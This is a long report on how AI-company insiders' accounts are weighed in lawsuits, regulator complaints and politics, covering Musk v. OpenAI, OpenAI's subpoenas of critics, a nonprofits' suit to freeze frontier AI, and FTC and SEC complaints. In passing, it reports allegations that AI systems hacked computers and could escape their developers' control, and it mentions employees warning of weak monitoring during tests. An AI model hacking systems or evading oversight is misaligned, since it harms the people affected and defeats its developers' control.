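Courts give an insider's account little weight until the insider swears to it and the other side can question them. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge refused to accept a brief from 12 former employees in 2025, but a jury heard one of the 12 testify a year later. The jury then rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late, so no court has decided whether the conduct the insiders described was illegal. A regulator can start investigating after receiving an unsworn letter, though the public may never learn what the regulator did.

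### What a court does with an insider's account

| Form | Sworn? | Can the other side question the insider? | How the court uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | Usually not | No | The judge assumes it is true when deciding whether to dismiss the case, but it proves nothing |
| Friend-of-the-court brief, from someone outside the case | No | No | The judge may use it to understand the legal issues, or refuse it |
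| Written declaration | Yes | Not at first, though often later | The judge can rely on it for early orders, or to decide whether the case needs a trial |
| Testimony at trial | Yes | Yes, in cross-examination | The jury or judge can treat it as proof |

The company's lawyers can cross-examine a witness about how they know something, what they left out and what they stand to gain. An insider who has spoken only to a reporter does not have to answer those questions in public.

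A lawsuit also lets each side compel the other to produce evidence, which journalists cannot do. In discovery, the stage before trial, each party can demand relevant documents from the other, including damaging ones, and question people under oath in depositions.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had said little in public about why he helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. (Altman returned within a week.) In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also acknowledged that much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

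A plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting much discovery, and companies can ask to keep sensitive material from the public. For instance, when OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, the public version of its motion was redacted.

### The brief from 12 former employees

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

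On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who had represented Daniel Kokotajlo, asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a brief from Kokotajlo and 11 other former OpenAI employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy. According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), they argued that a restructuring that ended the nonprofit's control would break OpenAI's founding commitments and betray the staff and donors who had relied on them.

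Former staff could describe that reliance from experience. Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in a declaration that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic employees. He based this partly on his belief that Altman had lied to staff about the exit contracts. Markov could testify to what Altman told employees, but his view of why OpenAI wrote the charter was an inference.

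Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on 1 May. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), she explained that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. At that stage she was assuming that Musk's allegations were true and asking only whether they amounted to a legal claim, so more facts from people outside the case could not affect the answer. She dismissed Musk's claim that his emails with OpenAI's founders formed an express contract, but let him pursue claims of implied contract and fraud.

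The refusal therefore left open whether the former employees were right. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who was local counsel on their brief, pointed out on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the court had yet to decide whether OpenAI had broken a contract or committed fraud.

Less than two weeks after Lessig's filing, some of the former employees also joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could consider facts that didn't bear on the judge's decision. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It isn't clear how much the insiders contributed to that decision.

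### What the jury heard

In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear and sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Rosie Campbell, one of the 12 former employees, testified in early May. She had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and said she left at the end of 2024, after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported. The jury also watched recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former director who had voted to remove Altman. McCauley said the board was not confident it had the information it needed to make decisions. Musk's lawyers used this to argue that Altman had left the board unable to hold the company to its mission. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert on nonprofit governance was the third witness that day to suggest that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling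 its mission.

McCauley's testimony is strong evidence of how well informed the directors felt, because she had direct knowledge of it. It is weaker evidence of Altman's motives. Altman rebutted the criticism on 12 May, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

The testimony criticized Musk as well as Altman. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), jurors heard that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical ability to oversee AI development.

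On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows they answered only the questions about time limits. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates for Musk's three claims that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. Campbell's and McCauley's most important evidence concerned later events, so it probably had little effect on the outcome.

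Musk said he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The appeal would be difficult because the verdict rested on a finding of fact, which appeal courts seldom overturn. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). No appeal ruling had turned up by early December. For now, neither side can fairly claim that the trial proved or disproved the insiders' accounts of OpenAI.

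### When a competitor uses the testimony

In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI that he has since merged with SpaceX, so anything that held OpenAI back would have helped his own company. OpenAI's counterclaims accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI", The Hill reported. Musk denied that the suit was a competitive tactic, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* said the timing of his filings did little to dispel that suspicion.

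Musk's motives don't make Campbell's testimony false. She would presumably have given the same account of the disbanded teams if a charity had called her. But each side chooses its witnesses, and when the plaintiff has a commercial interest, the company can more easily talk about him instead of the evidence.

The plaintiff may also have different goals from the insiders. The former employees wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI. In 2018 Musk had proposed taking control himself, either through a majority stake or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

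Witnesses can also have financial interests. Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. Greed is therefore an unlikely explanation for his declaration.

Insiders' statements can be used against their own goals. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI unit over an alleged agreement to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that their main evidence is the executives' public agreement on 12 September. They also cite the July statement in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The employees wanted governments to help the whole industry slow down, but the subscribers argue that competition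 law forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to do so.

The employees' statement is weak evidence of a secret deal, since they published it and addressed it to the government. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage staff from signing similar statements in the future.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also used discovery against organisations outside the case. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it or its restructuring, according to NBC News. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

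Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. By his account, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was sponsoring SB 53, a California AI safety bill, when the subpoena was delivered.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position soon after he sued, and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Kwon said it was normal to subpoena outsiders who involve themselves in a case.

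Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, which had also criticised xAI. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents of its lobbying. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, similarly complained about the breadth of the demands he received.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and a hidden link between a plaintiff and supposedly independent critics could matter in a trial. But OpenAI could have answered that question by asking for records of payments from Musk and contacts with him, and it didn't need Calvin's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who had defended company secrecy during the Right to Warn debate, publicly criticised the subpoenas while still working at OpenAI.

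The demand for messages with former employees is the most serious part of the subpoena for whistleblowers. An insider may trust a campaign group to keep their name secret, but the group can't promise that a court will never order it to hand over the insider's messages. Recipients can object to a subpoena, and a judge can narrow it. Calvin said that Encode refused to provide documents and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. But a small group has to pay a lawyer to refuse, and an insider who hears about the subpoena may decide not to write to the group.

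### The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to freeze the development of more powerful AI. The four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. One of their lawyers is from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

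The nonprofits want the court to order two things, according to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*:

- The companies must not build or deploy AI systems more capable than their current best ones.
- They must not let AI systems direct AI research autonomously.

Their only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

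1. building AI that improves itself;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or property. They also cite a California law that bars AI developers from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

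#### Executives' words instead of employees'

In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund and others), the nonprofits rely mainly on company leaders and recent incidents. The opening pages quote Altman, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits also cite a Google DeepMind paper and a document that Anthropic filed with the SEC before listing its shares. None of these statements comes from a dissenting employee. The DeepMind paper is the closest to an employees' account, but the company published it.

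Current and former employees are more prominent in the publicity about the case. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* reprinted the press release, in which Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, referred to warnings from "experts inside of AI companies." CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentioned an Anthropic employee's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, but neither this estimate nor Aroneanu's statement is evidence in the case.

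The nonprofits have a good legal reason to prefer executives' statements. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. California's Evidence Code makes an exception for statements by a company's authorised representative when an opponent uses them against the company. A chief executive speaking for the company easily qualifies, but an ordinary researcher posting on X probably doesn't. To use Jacob Coxon's warning as proof of danger, the nonprofits would probably have to call him as a witness, and Anthropic's lawyers could then ask him about the communications firm.

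Some of the executives' statements are also poor evidence. Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, so he may not have been speaking for the company. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is a formal company statement, but companies list worst cases in such documents so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned.

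Employees could help most by supporting the claim that the companies *know* they can't reliably control their systems. The two OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring would be much better evidence of this than a decade-old remark. If the case reaches discovery, the nonprofits could demand those emails, the executives' replies and records of the internal debates that Axios described in November.

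California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits suing AI companies say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court has accepted that kind of loss before, but the judge would still have to decide whether a court, rather than the legislature, should halt work across an industry. No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, and no ruling has turned up since.

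In September, Florida asked a judge for a narrower order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A lawsuit may therefore affect a company before any ruling, though the summer's incidents had given OpenAI other reasons to pause.

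### Two complaints to regulators

An insider can write to a regulator without a lawyer, a legal claim of their own or a sworn statement, and the agency can demand documents without suing first. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 as part of an inquiry into safety incidents. But the insider has to connect the danger to conduct the agency can punish, which for both the FTC and the SEC is often a misleading statement.

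#### Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, on 6 March 2024. He had been testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. CNBC reported that the tool had produced sexualised images of women and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, in response to prompts that didn't ask for anything so extreme.

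Jones had raised the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023, and the company referred him to OpenAI, whose model powered the tool. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete. He also contacted members of Congress before he turned to the FTC.

Offensive pictures are not necessarily illegal, but the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about a product's safety, so Jones concentrated on marketing. He argued that Microsoft presented the product as suitable for everyone, including children, although the company knew about the problems. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and change the app's age rating.

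Jones's claims were unusually easy to check because the tool was public, and CNBC reproduced the kinds of image he described. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. Within days it had blocked some of the prompts he had reported. Microsoft probably acted quickly more because of the press coverage than because of the letter, since no FTC action against the company over the complaint is known.

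#### Google and the Israeli contractor

A former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the SEC, which The Washington Post reported in February 2026. According to the former employee, someone using an Israeli military email address asked Google customer support in July 2024 for help making its Gemini model better at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google staff allegedly offered suggestions and ran tests.

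The SEC doesn't enforce ethical principles, and helping a military contractor is not securities fraud. The former employee turned the broken promise into a claim about investors in four steps:

1. Google's published AI principles at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.
2. Google also referred to its principles in documents for investors.
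3. By helping the contractor, Google broke them.
4. Investors had therefore received a misleading description of how the company behaved.

In 2024, OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers used a different part of securities law when they complained that their contracts obstructed reports to the SEC. The Google complaint concerns the company's conduct towards a customer, so other AI employees could copy the approach whenever a listed company breaks a specific safety promise to investors.

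Google denies breaking its principles. It says its staff answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The spending figure weakens the third step only a little, because a promise never to do something applies to small accounts too. It weakens the fourth step much more. A misleading statement breaks securities law only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a tiny account is unlikely to matter financially to Alphabet's shareholders. The former employee could reply that investors would care about damage to Google's reputation or a wider pattern of ignoring the principles, but one support request can't establish a pattern.

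The wording of a promise also matters, because courts often dismiss vague statements about responsibility as "puffery", corporate boasting that no sensible investor relies on. A list of uses that a company will not pursue is more specific and easier to disprove. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so a similar request today would be harder to turn into a complaint. The SEC has announced no action over the 2024 request.

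## How reliable are insiders' reports, and do they change what companies do?

Later evidence has mostly supported insiders at AI companies when they described contracts and emails they had seen themselves. Their forecasts are much harder to check. Companies have often responded to public pressure within days when the requested change was specific and easy to make, such as deleting a contract clause. There is much less evidence that insiders have slowed the development of powerful AI, and it comes mainly from one cancelled release at OpenAI.

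### How a damaged reputation hurts an AI company

A company usually responds to an insider's report because it fears what other people will do, since the report doesn't force anyone to act. Staff may leave, customers may switch to a competitor, investors may pay less for the company's shares, and regulators may start asking questions.

AI companies have good reason to worry about losing staff, because each employee brings in a lot of revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and over $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public.) Anthropic told investors it might fail to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some people leave on principle. When Jacob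 Coxon resigned, he called on other researchers to follow his lead, Fortune (2026) reported. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google DeepMind, later quit because he thought AI was progressing too fast, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. But no figures have turned up showing that an AI company struggled to hire after a scandal.

Resignations can also reduce the internal pressure on a company to change. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left around 1 October 2026 and called the company's safety culture broken. He thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but said OpenAI moved too fast for that to be realistic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

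The best numbers are about customers. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous strikes. On Friday 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. On Saturday, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times Friday's rate (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*). Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in the US App Store, though one analytics firm thought other factors might have contributed (Qazinform, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal*).

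By Monday, Sam Altman had admitted that the Pentagon deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and had announced new terms against domestic surveillance, SFist reported in *Sam Altman Admits Friday Pentagon Deal Was Rushed* (2026).

Those customers were reacting to a public contract and a competitor's refusal, not to a whistleblower. The damage was also limited. Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by 31 May. Yet ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). No similar data have turned up for the exit contracts, the OpenAI dismissals or Coxon's resignation.

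Investors have shown little sign of being deterred. Three weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its previous one, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It passed that figure when its shares began trading in November. Its filing had 93 pages of risks, including human extinction and harm to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor who had read the filing would have learned little from Coxon. OpenAI may be a partial exception, since Altman has delayed its listing amid growing safety risks, though that probably has more to do with what its models did than with any insider's report.

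Regulators can do more than the others because they can demand documents and sue. OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control after talks with two attorneys general, and said it had paused some training after Florida went to court. In both cases, officials also had reasons to act besides insiders' reports.

Insiders seem to have improved campaigners' access to lawmakers. Nate Soares, who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, went to Washington after Coxon's resignation to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came with questions. But the White House responded to the autumn's warnings mainly by getting six companies to promise to police themselves.

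### Does pressure have a good record?

Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. In an episode about the autumn's scandals, he argued that pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He wants staff, journalists, experts and campaigners to apply more of it. He says it works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He also argues that AI is moving too fast to wait for new laws.

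One of his examples is a federal AI bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had drafted and was privately showing to people in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to a dangerous training run, a single court in Washington would decide, and any order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer make companies publish safety plans or report incidents. This would have removed many of the legal duties that AI employees in California can now report their companies for breaching.

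After heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part about state laws. But Wiblin says the promised changes would not fix his main objection, that states could not halt training. It also isn't clear that an employee leaked the draft, since people in Congress had seen it too.

Wiblin is trying to persuade people to apply more pressure, so he has a reason to emphasise successes. The table also includes failures.

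| Episode | What people asked for | What happened next | How soon | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft engineer's letter to the FTC, March 2024 | Withdraw an image generator or add warnings | Microsoft blocked some prompts | Days | Press coverage of the images |
| OpenAI's exit contracts, May 2024 | Stop using vested equity to silence people | OpenAI released most former staff | 6 days | OpenAI says it was already fixing the papers |
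| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Four promises to protect critics | OpenAI did not adopt them | No change | California later required anonymous channels, but that law had many other supporters |
| Complaint to the SEC, July 2024 | Fines and enforcement | No known SEC action; OpenAI said it had voided all non-disparagement terms | 30 days | It had already released most people in May |
| Former OpenAI staff on its restructuring, April 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | OpenAI agreed | Weeks | Attorneys general and Elon Musk's lawsuit |
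| Emails from two OpenAI employees, before July 2026 | Monitor models properly during tests | The employees say OpenAI added no security measures | No change before the Hugging Face attack | Executives wanted to keep to the launch schedule |
| Staff letter on the Pentagon, sent to OpenAI, February 2026 | Resist the Pentagon's demands | OpenAI kept its deal but tightened it | 3 days after the deal | Customers were leaving |
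| The same letter, sent to Google | The same | Google agreed to "all lawful use" | No change; it signed in April | It may have lost few customers |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Stop racing to superintelligence | Four chief executives called for a slower pace | 4 days | The summer's hacking incidents |
| OpenAI researchers' concerns about a new model, September 2026 | Deal with dangers found in testing | OpenAI cancelled the release | During testing | Poor test results and outside pressure |
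| Open letter from OpenAI's dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Keep working with outside safety groups | OpenAI signed agreements with four | 39 days | Commitments to the White House |
| Leak of Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Let states stop dangerous AI | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it | Days | It was still a draft |

The company made at least one change in eight of the twelve cases. But the list includes only cases that reached the press, so it leaves out warnings that managers quietly ignored or acted on. Nearly every change could also plausibly be explained by something other than the insider's report.

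When a company changes its practices soon after a news report, the report didn't necessarily cause the change. On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic announced its more generous terms for METR two days later, but it must have been negotiating them for longer than that.

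The two Pentagon cases make a more useful comparison because about 950 OpenAI and Google employees signed one letter to both companies, according to Observer's *Sam Altman Caught in Fallout From Dario Amodei’s Pentagon Standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which was losing customers, tightened its contract. Google later accepted terms far worse than OpenAI's, according to thezvi's *AI #166*. Customers and bad publicity therefore probably influenced OpenAI more than its staff did. Altman told employees that same week that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military strikes were good or bad, according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt.

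Most of the successful demands were also easy to meet. Deleting a clause or inviting an assessor takes a company little effort, while slowing down could lose it the lead. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The release didn't break a promise, but it limits how much the essay can count as a result of Coxon's warning.

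OpenAI's cancelled release is the best counterexample, because giving up a finished model is expensive. Delo's *Podjetja UI niso niti približno dovolj previdna* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring were asking managers to slow a test down, while these researchers had test results for a model the company was deciding whether to release. An internal warning may work better when it is part of a decision managers have to make anyway. But OpenAI was under intense outside pressure by then, so the same warning might have failed a year earlier.

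Pressure on one company can also change what another does. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's severance agreements contained hidden non-disparagement clauses, which the company dropped only after people criticised OpenAI's. If so, the 2024 reports about OpenAI also helped staff at its main competitor.

Wiblin is therefore right that pressure often gets a quick response, but it is harder to confirm his explanation that companies fear losing staff. Spending would be a better test of whether pressure changes a company's priorities. Anthropic has said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. If it keeps publishing that figure, outsiders can see whether it rises.

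### What research on corporate fraud adds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by the finance professors Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), is the best-known study of who uncovers corporate fraud. They collected the reported fraud cases from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Screening out frivolous lawsuits left 216 cases, including Enron. They then read each case's history to find out who had exposed the fraud.

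In the 2007 version of the study, Dyck and colleagues found that employees had revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%. People whose job was to find fraud discovered 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

Employees generally seemed to lose by speaking up. The main exception was people who could bring a "qui tam" lawsuit, in which a private person sues over fraud against the government and keeps a share of the money recovered. The researchers found that these rewards encouraged reporting without producing too many frivolous suits, and recommended extending them to other corporate fraud.

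The SEC's own rewards have recently become smaller and less predictable. The agency paid more than $60 million to 48 people in the financial year to September 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), down from over $255 million to 47 people the year before (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August 2026, total payments were slightly above the previous year's pace, but the average award was the smallest ever (Wang, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, 2026).

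The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. It denied award claims from 275 people. A denial doesn't mean the tip was false, because the SEC also refuses to pay for information that its staff never used or that the person didn't know independently.

Two lessons probably carry over to AI. No single group in the study uncovered more than a fifth of the frauds, so relying on just one of employees, regulators or outside assessors would be unwise. Financial rewards also encourage people to report, and most AI insiders can't expect any. A qui tam suit might cover a company that lied to a government customer about its safety tests, but not one that took a dangerous risk without lying about it.

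The comparison with fraud is weaker on reliability. Dyck and colleagues started with frauds that had come to light, so they couldn't measure how often employees' accusations are wrong. Fraud is also easier to establish afterwards, because it has a legal definition and leaves financial records. If someone warns in 2026 that AI may escape human control by 2030, there may be no document yet that could show whether they are right.

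### How to judge a report

The SEC asks whistleblowers for "specific, timely and credible" information, according to its notice *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. For reports about AI companies, six questions cover most of what matters.

1. Did the person see it themselves? An engineer who ran a test knows more about it than a colleague who heard about it at lunch.
2. Are there documents? OpenAI had much less room to dispute its exit contracts once Vox had published them.
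3. Is the claim specific enough for someone to disprove?
4. Does anyone support it independently? Two dozen sources at one company are less useful if they have all heard the same rumour.
5. What does the speaker stand to gain or lose? Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong.
6. How has the company answered? When Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, it pointed to its safety tests and scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That reply doesn't settle whether the tests are good enough.

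In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that about half of the OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. AGI is AI that can do most things as well as humans can. His claim is a good test case, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* gives the details.

| Question | Kokotajlo's claim |
|---|---|
| First-hand? | Partly. He worked at OpenAI until April 2024, but others left after him |
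| Documents? | None published, though anyone can check where a named researcher works |
| Specific? | Yes. He said a group of about 30 had shrunk to about 16, but he chose whom to count |
| Independent support? | Good. The Decoder names ten people who left, out of the 14 or so his numbers imply |
| Gain or loss? | He had risked about $2 million to be able to criticise OpenAI, but he was also campaigning against its position on a California AI bill |
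| Company's answer? | No OpenAI figure for the group has turned up |

Kokotajlo's figure for how many people left OpenAI is fairly credible. His explanation, that they left because OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, is weaker because he did not discuss each person's reasons. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Two of the best-known people who left, Jan Leike and John Schulman, went to Anthropic to keep working on safety, so they had evidently lost confidence in OpenAI more than in AI development. A politician could fairly cite Kokotajlo for the number of departures, but not as proof that half the team resigned in protest.

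### What political use costs

People often drop the caveats from insiders' reports when they repeat them. Delo wrote that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. The estimate was actually Evan Hubinger's personal one, and Delo left out his caveat about current models.

Delo presented Robinson, alongside Coxon, as the next in a line of people resigning to warn about AI. But thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction. His essay looked "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and called for a change of culture and for help from experts in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. A senator who cited him in support of a pause would be using his credibility to promote a proposal that isn't his. That would be a loss, because his advice is more practical than most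 and companies could follow it without waiting for Congress.

Staff can also become associated with a political party. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" in February, and Democrats made most of the calls for urgent action after Coxon's resignation. A Republican who already distrusts Anthropic may dismiss a warning from its staff without considering it. That would waste unusually broad agreement between the parties, as the pollster David Shor found that large majorities in both wanted immediate government action on AI. Insiders can reduce the risk by briefing both parties at the same time, though they can't control who quotes them.

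The third drawback is secrecy, because a company that expects its researchers' messages to appear in a senator's letter has a reason to let fewer people see sensitive information. Anthropic warned investors that outsiders could pressure its employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Thezvi writes that AI companies discourage current staff from discussing extinction risk in public, mostly through their culture but sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. The pressure isn't absolute, since Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed Coxon while working at Anthropic.

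Companies would guard their designs even if politicians never quoted insiders, but tighter secrecy also affects people who don't want to talk to the press. If Tomek Korbak is right that his former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to raise safety concerns, the company may learn less about its own mistakes.
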